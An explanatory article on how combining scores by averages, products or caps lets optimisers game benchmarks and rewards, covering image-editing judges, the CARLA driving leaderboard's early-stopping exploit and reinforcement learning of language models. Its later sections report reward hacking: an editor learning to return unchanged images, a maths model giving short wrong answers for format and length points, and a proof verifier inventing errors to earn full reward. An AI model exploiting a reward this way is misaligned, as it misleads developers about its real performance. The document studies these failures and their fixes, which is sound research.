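Hard gates are still in use. *QSAR-ML- and Metadynamics-Guided Design of Symmetrical Bis-Indanones to Overcome Mutational Anchor Loss* (2026), for example, applies one to candidate drugs for a different protein. Medina and Janet tested two gentler methods at AstraZeneca in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026). One includes the model's confidence in its prediction as another component of the geometric mean. The other leaves the reward unchanged and gives molecules with uncertain predictions less influence on training.

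Medina and Janet's most realistic test used a potency model trained on 800 molecules. A second model, trained on about 36,000, stood in for the truth. When the search ignored uncertainty, the first model overestimated potency by about 0.9 pIC50 points on average, roughly an eightfold error in concentration, and the overestimate grew as the search went on. Medina and Janet counted a molecule as a hit if every component scored above 0.65, and as a true hit if it also qualified under the second model.

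Adding confidence to the geometric mean reduced the overestimate but left about as many false hits as ignoring uncertainty. Reducing the influence of uncertain molecules gave the most hits and the fewest false ones. A likely reason is that the components of a product can offset one another, so a higher predicted potency can make up for low confidence in the prediction. The best gain Medina and Janet report across the study is a rise in the share of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75, with nearly twice as many true hits in total.

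The extra component did better in a simulated test, where Medina and Janet added random errors that grew with distance from the training data. It nearly halved the number of false hits, but the simulation was probably too easy. Even the search that ignored uncertainty drifted towards reliable molecules, apparently because random errors made the reward too erratic to learn from. The small potency model's errors, by contrast, were mostly in one direction, which gives a search a steady signal to follow. Using both methods at once moved the search towards familiar molecules fastest, but it also found substantially fewer hits in several of the simulated tests.

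## Image editing and personalised images: following the instruction while preserving the original

An image editor told to "make the jacket red" should change the jacket and leave the face and the background alone. In personalised image generation, the user supplies a picture of a particular dog and a prompt such as "the dog on a beach", and the result has to fit the prompt while still showing that dog. In both tasks, returning the source picture unchanged preserves it perfectly, just as copying the input does in text style transfer.

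Most recent benchmarks use a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to judge the results, but they differ in how they combine its ratings.

### VIEScore

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, proposed a formula that later benchmarks and training rewards adopted. For each edited image, the judge gives four ratings from 0 to 10. Two of them, for carrying out the instruction and for not changing anything else, make up semantic consistency. The other two, for looking natural and for having no distortions or other artifacts, make up perceptual quality. Each component is the lower of its two ratings, and the overall score is

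VIEScore = √(semantic consistency × perceptual quality)

The table gives made-up ratings for four attempts at the red jacket.

| Output | Instruction | Restraint | Naturalness | No artifacts | Arithmetic mean | VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photo | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Only the collar turns red | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Red jacket, but the face changes and the image blurs | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
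| Good edit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the unchanged photo above the clumsy edit, while VIEScore gives the unchanged photo zero. But the photo with a red collar, which is nearly a copy, beats the clumsy edit on both measures. The judge gives it partial credit for following the instruction and a 9 for perceptual quality, because the rest of the picture is still a real photograph. The judge rates quality without seeing the source, so it cannot tell that the editor changed almost nothing. Ku and colleagues had a good reason to hide the source, since showing it to the judge GPT-4v lowered the correlation between its quality ratings and people's from 0.43 to 0.23.

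The square root makes partial credit more valuable. With perceptual quality at 9, raising semantic consistency from 0 to 1 increases VIEScore from 0 to 3, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.5. The root doesn't change how outputs rank on a single image, but it can change how editors rank when a benchmark averages over many images. Suppose one editor makes only minimal changes and gets 3 for semantic consistency on every image, while another gets 9 on 40% of the images and 0 on the rest. If perceptual quality is 9 throughout, the first editor wins on VIEScore, by 5.2 to 3.6. Without the root, the average products are 27 and 32.4 out of 100, and the second editor wins.

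The score also depends on the judge noticing what changed. For editing by text instruction, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated at 0.38 with human ratings, close to the 0.42 between human raters, but GPT-4v's correlated at only 0.25. Ku and colleagues found that the judges often missed small changes and took a successfully edited image to be identical to its source. A correct but subtle edit can therefore score zero under this formula.

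### GEdit-Bench and what people preferred

GEdit-Bench applies VIEScore to 606 editing requests based on ones that people had posted online. *Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark along with an editor of the same name, and tested eight systems. Averaging the scores for instruction following and image quality, instead of multiplying them, would not change the order of the eight, because systems that followed instructions better mostly also produced cleaner images.

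The published overall scores are lower than the average component scores suggest. Step1X-Edit averaged 7.13 for semantic consistency and 7.00 for perceptual quality. The root of their product is 7.06, but its overall score was 6.44. For InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, the root is 4.52 and the overall score was 3.22. This gap arises when a benchmark takes the root for each image and then averages the results. That average can never exceed the root of the multiplied component averages, and it falls further below when a system fails completely on some images and does well on others.

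The formula may give too little weight to preservation. Liu and colleagues had 55 people rate the output of four systems. On the 434 requests that every tested system answered, people's assessment of Google's Gemini differed from the judge's.

| System | VIEScore (judged by GPT-4.1) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.59 | 6.96 |
| Doubao | 7.14 | 6.32 |
| Step1X-Edit | 6.62 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 6.48 | 7.11 |

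Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's high human rating to how well it kept people and objects recognisable. The minimum in the formula could explain why the judge's score did not reflect this. If an image gets 6 for following the instruction, its semantic consistency is at most 6, whether it gets 6 or 10 for restraint. But across all 606 requests, people ranked GPT-4o first and Gemini third, so the preference for Gemini depended on the selection of images.

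### A cap instead of a product

The benchmark in *ImgEdit* (2025) deals with copying differently. GPT-4o rates each result from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, on the quality of the edit and on preserving details, but the ratings for quality and preservation may not exceed the rating for following the instruction.

ImgEdit penalises doing too little much more strictly than doing too much, because only the instruction rating caps the others. An unchanged photo should get 1 for the instruction, which reduces its other ratings to 1 and gives it the lowest possible score. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but ruins the rest of the picture could get 5, 5 and 1, which averages 3.7 if the three ratings count equally. VIEScore would give the same edit zero if the judge rated it 0 for preserving the rest of the picture.

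### Re-ranking DreamBench++

For personalised images, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *DreamBench++*, used a plain product. GPT-4o rates how well each image preserves the subject or style of the reference (concept preservation) and how well it fits the text (prompt following), each from 0 to 4. Peng and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and rank systems by

concept preservation × prompt following

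The benchmark has 150 reference images with nine prompts each. The table re-ranks its seven systems by the average of the two components, and also by the product of the ratings people gave each system. Ranks are in brackets.

| System | Concept preservation | Prompt following | Average | Product | Product of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.598 | 0.865 | 0.732 (1) | 0.517 (1) | 0.469 (1) |
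| IP-Adapter | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.617 (3) | 0.380 (2) | 0.392 (3) |
| Emu2 | 0.528 | 0.690 | 0.609 (4) | 0.364 (3) | 0.263 (6) |
| DreamBooth | 0.494 | 0.721 | 0.608 (5) | 0.356 (4) | 0.308 (4) |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.833 | 0.413 | 0.623 (2) | 0.344 (5) | 0.408 (2) |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.547 | 0.495 | 0.521 (6) | 0.271 (6) | 0.296 (5) |
| Textual Inversion | 0.378 | 0.624 | 0.501 (7) | 0.236 (7) | 0.191 (7) |

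IP-Adapter-Plus drops from second place to fifth when systems are ranked by the product of the two scores instead of their average, and the three systems that overtake it each move up one place. It is by far the best at preserving the reference and the worst at following the prompt. Its ratio of preservation to prompt following is 2.0, the highest of the seven systems, and Peng and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that a system sticks too closely to the reference.

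With human ratings, however, IP-Adapter-Plus comes second even on the product. People gave it 0.541 for prompt following, while GPT-4o gave it 0.413. GPT-4o's score is 24% lower, which by itself lowers the product by 24%. The fall of IP-Adapter-Plus to fifth place therefore depends on the judge as much as on the multiplication.

DreamBench++ multiplies average preservation by average prompt following, since its published products match that calculation. Like the early style-transfer scores, it can therefore reward a mixture of two bad strategies. If a system copied the reference for half of the prompts (scoring 1 for preservation and 0.25 for prompt following) and ignored it for the rest (scoring 0 and 1), its product would be 0.31, which is higher than BLIP-Diffusion's. Multiplying the two scores for each image and then averaging would give 0.125.

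A system that copied the reference image every time would also score above zero. Its preservation score would be 1, so its product would equal its prompt-following score, and a reference photo of a dog already shows part of what "the dog on a beach" describes. If the judge gave such copies an average of 1 out of 4 for prompt following, the system would score 0.25, higher than Textual Inversion.

### Copied faces

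Copying is a particular problem when the subject is a person. In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a "copy-paste" failure, in which a model reproduces the face in the reference photo instead of showing the same person with another pose, expression or lighting. They trace it to a shortage of training data with several photos of each person. Without such data, most methods train a model to reconstruct the photo it was given, which teaches it to copy. The images closely resemble the reference but give the user less control, since a prompt for a laughing face may produce the reference's neutral expression.

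The usual measure of identity makes this worse. It compares the generated face with the reference face, using a face-recognition network, and so a pasted face gets the highest possible score. *FlashFace* (2024) had compared the generated face with a second real photo of the person as well, the target, and defined

Paste = similarity to the reference − similarity to the target

Suppose the two real photos have a similarity of 0.6. A pasted face has a similarity of 1 to the reference and 0.6 to the target, so its Paste value is 0.4. A new view of the person with a similarity of 0.6 to both photos has a Paste value of 0. One system, InstantID, had a very high Paste value in FlashFace's tests.

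Xu and colleagues' benchmark, MultiID-Bench, also has a copy-paste measure. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which uses the benchmark, takes similarity to the second photo as its main identity score and reports similarity to the reference only as a supplement. This corrects the identity score itself. In a product of scores such as the one in *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), which combines identity with fit to the prompt, a pasted face would still get full marks for identity if it were compared only with the reference.

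### Using the judges' scores as rewards

In 2025 and 2026 several teams used judges' scores to train image models by reinforcement learning. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used VIEScore's geometric mean directly as the reward. They first tried Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, as the judge, then trained a specialised judge, EditScore, on ratings from GPT-4.1. The editor they trained, OmniGen2, had an overall GEdit-Bench score of 6.28 before reinforcement learning.

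| Judge that supplied the reward | GEdit-Bench score after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 |
| EditScore, 7 billion parameters | 6.68 |
| EditScore, 8 billion parameters, newer base model | 6.89 |

Training with the general-purpose Qwen models was unstable, and they were especially bad at judging preservation. When scoring two edits of the same picture, the 72-billion-parameter version favoured the one that experts thought better preserved the original in only 43.5% of cases. This is worse than guessing, probably because a judge that overlooks small differences produces many ties, which the test counts as mistakes. Averaging four of EditScore's ratings raised its accuracy on preservation from 59% to 72%, perhaps partly by breaking ties.

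The gains on GEdit-Bench somewhat overstate the improvement, because EditScore was trained on GPT-4.1's ratings under the same formula. On EmuEdit, another set of editing tasks, training with the smaller EditScore raised a measure of image similarity from 0.822 to 0.870, but the match between the edited image and its description stayed at 0.31. The editor may now do less accidental damage, or it may just make smaller changes.

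### A reward that taught an editor to do nothing

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit to maximise the average of two scores from a judge, 0.5E + 0.5C, with each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Execution (E) measured how well the edit followed the instruction, and consistency (C) measured how well the rest of the image was preserved. Consistency was much easier to raise than execution, and the editor ended up returning images nearly identical to its input.

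An unchanged image has E = 0 and C = 1, so it earns 0.5. An honest attempt with E = 0.5 and C = 0.4 earns only 0.45. Zhao and colleagues tried giving execution a weight of 0.6, which lowers the copy's reward to 0.4 and raises the attempt's to 0.46, but this only partly solved the problem. They then changed the formula to

reward = E × (0.6 + 0.4C)

When the two scores are multiplied, the copy gets a reward of 0 and the attempt gets 0.38. Starting from a copy, a small gain in execution raises the reward by the same amount, while a small loss of consistency has almost no effect on it.

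| Training reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The second row is the best published evidence of how these benchmarks score near-copies. Perceptual quality was higher than for any other system in the study, as expected for barely altered photographs, but the overall GEdit-Bench score was far below InstructPix2Pix's 3.68. If perceptual quality was about the same for every image, the averages are consistent with roughly one image in seven scoring about 7 for semantic consistency and the rest scoring 0. For the images that scored about 7, the judge may have failed to detect the lack of an edit, or a tiny change may have been enough.

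On ImgEdit, the near-copies scored 2.17, higher than InstructPix2Pix's 1.88. The cap prevents the average of the three ratings from exceeding the instruction rating, so the judge probably gave the near-copies at least 2.17 on average for following instructions. The cap penalises near-copies less when the judge rates them too generously on instruction following.

The new reward still lets a successful edit make up for damage to the rest of the picture. The factor in brackets never falls below 0.6, so poor consistency can reduce the reward by at most 40%. A complete edit that destroys the rest of the picture scores 0.6, the same as a 60% successful edit that preserves everything. Some leniency makes sense, since an instruction such as "replace the background" requires large changes that a judge may mistake for damage. Zhao and colleagues did not report a test of the plain product E × C, which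 would also give an unedited copy a score of zero, so their results do not show whether the floor helped.

They found a different loophole when training a model to generate images from text alone. They rewarded the model only for following the prompt, and for short prompts that just named objects, it learned to draw black silhouettes of them. They fixed this with the same kind of formula, multiplying the prompt-following score by 0.4 + 0.6 × image quality.

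Weighted sums caused similar trouble in personalised generation. In *From Competition to Synergy* (2025), a model trained with equal weights on identity and prompt following overfitted to the subject, and its prompt following collapsed. Giving prompt following 1.5 times the weight prevented the collapse, but the model then learned identity poorly. *PSR* (2025) also used a weighted sum. It rewarded subject consistency, and added rewards for matching the prompt and for attractive images, partly to discourage copy-paste.

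### Better measures of preservation

Measuring preservation more precisely does not by itself prevent copying. *ProductConsistency* (2026) describes an editor for product photos whose reward compared only the product's region before and after the edit, so that changes to the background would not lower the reward. The editor still learned to reproduce the input image, because leaving the product unchanged maximises the similarity.

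*CoCoEdit* (2026) instead compares pixels only outside the region that the instruction is meant to change. A necessary edit therefore doesn't lower the preservation score, which removes much of the conflict between preserving the image and following the instruction. An unchanged image still gets a perfect preservation score, so the reward also needs a component for following the instruction.

When no mask marks the region to edit, the judge has to work out which changes the instruction required. *PreserveReward* (2026) trains a judge for this purpose, which writes an explanation before giving a score. The paper describes reliable scoring of consistency as still difficult. In *VIEScore2*, Du, Ku and colleagues (2026) have the judge mark defects on a 16 × 16 grid laid over the image, so developers can check a low score against a specific location.

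A judge that works well as a reward can still be unreliable on many kinds of edit. *GEditBench v2* (2026) compared judges on 19 editing tasks. EditScore got less than 50 out of 100 on nine of them, including 35 on removing an object, while Gemini 3 Pro got at least 76 on every task.

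## Simulated driving: raising the score by stopping early

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, and the CARLA Leaderboard is a public contest for software that drives a car in it. The software receives camera images, other sensor readings and a rough description of the route, and it controls the steering, throttle and brakes. A good driving system should reach the destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic rules. These two goals conflict because the farther the car drives, the more chances it has to crash.

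The leaderboard multiplies a progress score by a safety score. A team can't game this by keeping its car still, because the car would complete 0% of its route and score zero despite a perfect safety record. In version 2.0, however, the best strategy for the leading teams was to drive a kilometre or two and then stop.

### How version 2.0 scored a drive

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the score for each route as

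driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion runs from 0 to 100. The infraction score starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a factor that depends on severity, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. If a car completes 80% of a route, hits two vehicles and runs one red light, its infraction score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.252, and its driving score is 80 × 0.252, or 20.2. The leaderboard uses per-item multiplication, calculating this product for each route and then averaging the results.

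Version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard had routes of one to two kilometres and six types of traffic hazard. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024) reports that its top scores rose from under 10 in 2020 to nearly 80 in 2023. But version 1.0 did not penalise slow driving, and *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) notes that cars drove so slowly that pedestrians became irrelevant. The top scores fell back into single digits after version 2.0 penalised cars for failing to keep up with traffic, raised the number of hazard types to 38 and lengthened the routes to about 10 kilometres.

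### Why stopping early pays

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that the low scores came partly from the formula. Suppose a car's violations multiply its infraction score by a factor I in each kilometre, on average. After completing a fraction x of a route that is L kilometres long, the car has driven xL kilometres, so its expected score is about

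100 × x × I^(xL)

The fraction x grows in a straight line, while I^(xL) shrinks exponentially. To find the peak, take the logarithm of the score and set its derivative to zero:

1/x + L ln I = 0, so x = −1/(L ln I)

The team estimated I at 0.43 for its own system, a version of the existing driving model TransFuser++. The official test routes averaged 10.295 kilometres. With these values, the peak is at x = 0.115, or about 1.2 kilometres into an average route.

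| Distance driven | Route completion | Infraction score | Expected driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 km | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 2 km | 19.4% | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 5 km | 48.6% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.3 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

In a product, only percentage changes matter. Driving a second kilometre doubles route completion, but driving a sixth raises it by only 20%. Each kilometre cuts the infraction score by 57%, however far the car has already gone. Even the second kilometre therefore lowers the product by 14%, since 2 × 0.43 is 0.86.

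Multiplying x by L gives the best stopping distance in kilometres, −1/ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. At that distance the expected infraction score is always 1/e, or about 0.37. Finishing the route is therefore best only if the car's infraction score would still be above 0.37 at the end. Two vehicle collisions reduce the score to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, just below that threshold. On a route of 10.295 kilometres, finishing is best only if I is at least 0.907.

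Longer routes make this standard harder to meet. On a 1.5-kilometre route, as in version 1.0, an I of 0.51 is enough to make finishing worthwhile. A system with an I of 0.43 would still score highest by stopping after 1.2 kilometres, but only slightly higher than if it finished.

The derivation assumes that violations accumulate evenly along the route. Zimmerlin acknowledges that they don't in practice, because violations come in whole numbers and some stretches are harder than others. The formula also applies the penalty to the average number of violations, while the leaderboard averages the penalties. If one drive has no vehicle collisions and another has four, the average infraction score is (1 + 0.13)/2, or 0.56. Two collisions on each drive, which is the same average, would give 0.36.

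The formula therefore underestimates expected scores and gives a stopping distance that is somewhat too short. Suppose all the violations were vehicle collisions that happened at random, at the rate that gives an I of 0.43. The expected infraction score would fall by 48% per kilometre instead of 57%, and the best stopping distance would be about 1.5 kilometres.

### The test

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the strategy on CARLA's 20 public validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres. They ran the same system with and without an instruction to stop after about 1.5 kilometres. They also tested a version trained without data from the town where these routes are. Each figure is the average of three evaluations.

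| System | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns, drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Trained without the test town, drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Trained without the test town, stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| Rule-based expert, drives on | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

(The infraction score of 0.43 in the second row is for the whole drive. It matches the estimate of I only by coincidence.)

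Stopping early gamed the metric, raising the first system's score more than fivefold although it drove no better. Multiplying the averages instead would not have prevented this, since the score would still have risen from 2.7 (68.5 × 0.04) to 4.9 (11.5 × 0.43).

Without early stopping, the version not trained in the test town scored slightly higher than the version trained there, 1.08 to 0.96, probably because it covered less of the route and had fewer chances to crash. With early stopping, the version trained there was clearly ahead. Early stopping therefore made the score a better guide to which system drove well, at least over the first kilometre and a half.

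The expert in the last row is a program that reads the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians directly from the simulator. Its average infraction score was above 0.37, so finishing its routes improved its overall score. The other systems had infraction scores far below 0.37 when they kept driving instead of stopping early.

Stopping the car was easy. The team's software used the speed sensor to measure the distance driven, then set the target speed to zero. If a car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, CARLA ends the route without reducing the infraction score. Stopping that soon probably also avoided the slow-driving penalty, because CARLA applies it each time the car completes a quarter of the route.

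The team set the stopping distance at 1.5 kilometres instead of the calculated 1.2 because early contest results suggested that the secret test routes had fewer hazards per kilometre. Its system came second in the 2024 contest's sensors track, where cars drive without a detailed map.

### What the other teams did

The winner of that track also stopped early. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discloses this and reports how its official score depended on the stopping distance.

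| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

CarLLaVA won with 6.87, ahead of the Tübingen team's 5.18. Its lead of 1.69 points is smaller than the 2.94-point difference between CarLLaVA's scores when stopping at 1.3 and 2.1 kilometres, so the choice of stopping distance could have decided the contest. CarLLaVA also waited until the car was driving straight before stopping, because another vehicle might hit a car stopped in a junction.

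However, scores varied between identical submissions. The CarLLaVA team submitted the same system three more times with a stopping distance of 2.1 kilometres and scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. Three submissions at 2.4 kilometres scored 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8. The averages, 5.87 and 5.8, are almost the same, so the apparent peak at 2.1 kilometres may be due to chance.

Zimmerlin and colleagues inferred that the other leading teams were also stopping early. No good entry had completed more than 18.1% of the test routes, and they concluded that all of these entries must stop early "either explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" matters because a low completion rate is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy. A car that crashes and gets stuck also completes little of its route. One older system, UniAD, completed only 1.4% of the validation routes without any instruction to stop. Technical failures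 can also lower the completion rate, and they left some routes missing from the Tübingen team's own official results.

The CARLA contest's organisers wrote that participants had "figured out over time" that the best approach was to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route. They said this went against the spirit of the leaderboard, because teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving systems.

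The teams that described the strategy in public were hardly cheating, since the rules allowed it and a team that refused to use it would have fallen far behind. Stopping is even sensible for a car that crashes more than once per kilometre. But the contest was meant to test who could drive a whole route, and the scores gave almost no information about the last eight kilometres.

### The formula in version 2.1

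In March 2025 CARLA changed how violations add up but kept the routes and hazards. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still defines the driving score as route completion times a penalty for infractions. The penalty is now

infraction score = 1 / (1 + weighted number of infractions)

| Violation | Factor in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | Infraction score in 2.1 after one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
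| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first violation lowers the infraction score about as much as before, but later ones lower it less. After ten vehicle collisions, the score is 0.125 in version 2.1, compared with 0.006 in version 2.0. CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but only the denominator of the score is linear in the number of violations.

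Let c be the weighted number of infractions that a car would commit over the whole route. If they accumulate evenly, the score after a fraction x of the route is

100x / (1 + cx)

The derivative of this expression is 100/(1 + cx)², which is positive, so driving further always raises the score. But the derivative shrinks quickly when c is large, and the score can never exceed 100/c.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports that TransFuser++ had 1.63 collisions with vehicles and 0.20 with pedestrians per kilometre on the validation routes. Ignoring other violations, that is 0.7 × 1.63 + 1 × 0.20, or 1.34 weighted infractions per kilometre, so c is 16.6 over 12.4 kilometres. The table uses these collision rates as a realistic example to compare the two formulas.

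| Share of the route driven | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 100% | less than 0.001 | 5.7 |

The repair kept the score a product but changed how quickly the penalty factor falls as route completion rises. An exponential penalty factor eventually falls faster than route completion rises, so the score starts to drop. The new factor falls at most in inverse proportion to the distance driven, which can cancel the gain in route completion but not outweigh it.

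At these collision rates, though, the new formula gives a car little reason to finish. The second half of the route, more than six kilometres of driving, adds only 0.3 points. Stopping early can also still raise the score if the road ahead is harder than the road behind. Halfway along the route in this example, driving one more kilometre raises the score if the car commits its usual 1.34 weighted infractions in that kilometre, but lowers it if the car commits more than about 1.5. Three vehicle collisions, which count as 2.1, would be enough to lower it. A system that recognised a difficult stretch in advance could therefore gain by stopping before it. CARLA's statement that the strategy "will no longer be valid" holds only for violations that accumulate evenly.

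Koran and colleagues used the new formula and did not stop the cars early. They tested on the validation routes because the official test server was inactive. TransFuser++ completed 39% of these routes and scored 4.44. Adding a module that warns the driving system of likely collisions significantly raised the score, in the statistical sense, to 5.07. Route completion and the infraction score both improved, so neither was traded for the other.

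### Penalties per kilometre

Version 2.1 still counts a car's total infractions, so a car that drives further usually gets a lower infraction score even if it drives no worse. This may have affected one of Koran and colleagues' comparisons, in which they trained the system with the warning module from the start instead of adding the module to a finished system. The new version drove 111.5 kilometres, compared with 104.3, and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58 compared with 1.61). But its infraction score was lower (0.199 compared with 0.217), and so was its driving score (4.88 compared with 5.07). Koran and colleagues attribute this to violations other than collisions, but the 7% longer distance could account for much of the difference.

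Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different fix before CARLA changed its formula. Their normalised driving score multiplies route completion by I, the penalty factor per kilometre, instead of by the penalty for the whole drive. If I stays constant, the expected score after completing a fraction x of the route is 100 × x × I. Each extra kilometre then adds the same amount, so the expected score is highest when the car finishes the route.

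The thesis tested this on the validation routes with a stop after one kilometre.

| Strategy | Route completion | Original driving score | Normalised driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 70.1% | 0.70 | 5.02 |
| Stop after 1 km | 8.0% | 4.81 | 0.98 |

The normalised score reverses the ranking and is harder to exploit by stopping before a difficult stretch. For a system that mainly hits other vehicles, stopping raises the score only if the collision rate on the road ahead exceeds the car's rate so far by about half a collision per kilometre. In version 2.1, the required difference shrinks as the car drives further, and halfway along the example route it is about a quarter of a collision per kilometre.

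Dividing the violations by distance makes scores much higher, however, so the team multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to bring scores back to their old range. The factor for hitting a pedestrian fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and the factor for running a stop sign fell from 0.8 to 0.16. This change makes the severity of a violation matter much less. Hitting one pedestrian used to lower the score as much as running 3.1 stop signs, but now lowers it only as much as running 1.3.

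Gerstenecker and colleagues adopted the normalised score for PlanT 2.0, a driving system that receives the positions of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images. They used this score only on the long validation routes and kept the official driving score for two benchmarks with shorter routes, where the original problem is much smaller. On the validation routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6, TransFuser++ scored 4.94, and the rule-based expert scored 61.55.

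PlanT 2.0 completed 90.6% of its routes and the expert completed 92.4%, so the gap between their scores comes almost entirely from violations. Two earlier designs of the system show the same effect. Both completed about 86% of the routes, but the one with 0.95 vehicle collisions per kilometre scored 8.1, while the one with 0.59 scored 21.3.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also point out that changing the penalty formula does not stop a car from trading a larger penalty for a smaller one. After a crash, the car can wait until the simulator clears the other vehicles away, which lowers the score less than another collision would. In version 2.1, the timeout for waiting has a penalty weight of 0.4, compared with 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. Waiting is risky, though, because the simulator may classify the car as blocked and end the route.

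## Training on proof checking and varied writing: products that closed a loophole

The CARLA teams had to work out when to stop driving, but in reinforcement learning the training algorithm finds such tricks by trial and error. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. Any metric a computer can calculate can serve as the reward.

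Most of the training runs below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest become less likely. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each.

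Training searches for high scores much more intensively than developers usually do when they tune a system to a benchmark. A benchmark scores a finished system, and the system's developers might revise it a few dozen times in response. A training run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each scores 80,000 answers in one pass and adjusts the model after every batch. If a few answers score well for the wrong reason, the algorithm makes such answers more common, so the model can come to exploit the reward without planning to.

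Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward that added scores for accuracy, format and length (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*). In just five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earned two of the three available points and was much easier to produce than a correct one.

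### Right grades for invented errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to grade mathematical proofs, so that its grades could serve as the reward for a model that writes them. This verifier lists a proof's errors and then gives a grade of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its first reward was

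format × score

Format is a gate for the required layout, and score is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's grade and an expert's.

This reward was already a product, but it had a loophole. On a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full marks by giving the right grade and listing errors that did not exist. Neither component depended on whether the listed errors were real, so changing the weights or exponents would not have helped.

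Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate some of the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the grade. Its rating became a third component:

reward = format × score × meta-verification

If a proof deserves a 0 and the verifier gives it a 0 because of an invented error, the old reward was 1 and the new one is 0. Averaging the three components instead of multiplying them would still have given 0.67.

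On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while grading accuracy stayed the same. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the meta-verifier that measured quality also supplied the reward. Shao and colleagues did not report a test of adding the three components instead of multiplying them, so their result is better evidence for including the missing component than for multiplication.

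The new component also has a gap. It covers only the errors the verifier reports, so missing another error seems to carry no penalty unless it changes the grade.

In 2026, models still often judged proofs correctly for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models judged 888 expert-annotated proofs. Each model's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. When a model's explanation also had to match the experts' analysis, the average score fell by 9.0 points, and GPT-5.5's score at its highest setting fell from 76.0 to 64.9.

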